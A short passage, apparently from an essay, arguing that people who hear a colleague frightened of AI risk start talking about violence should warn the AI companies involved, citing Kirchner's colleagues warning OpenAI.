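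Kirchner's colleagues warned OpenAI about him even though they thought it might be about to kill everyone. *You can't trust violence* reports that its writer also phoned several AI companies to warn them. An employee who hears a frightened colleague start to talk about hurting people should do the same, however much they agree about the danger.
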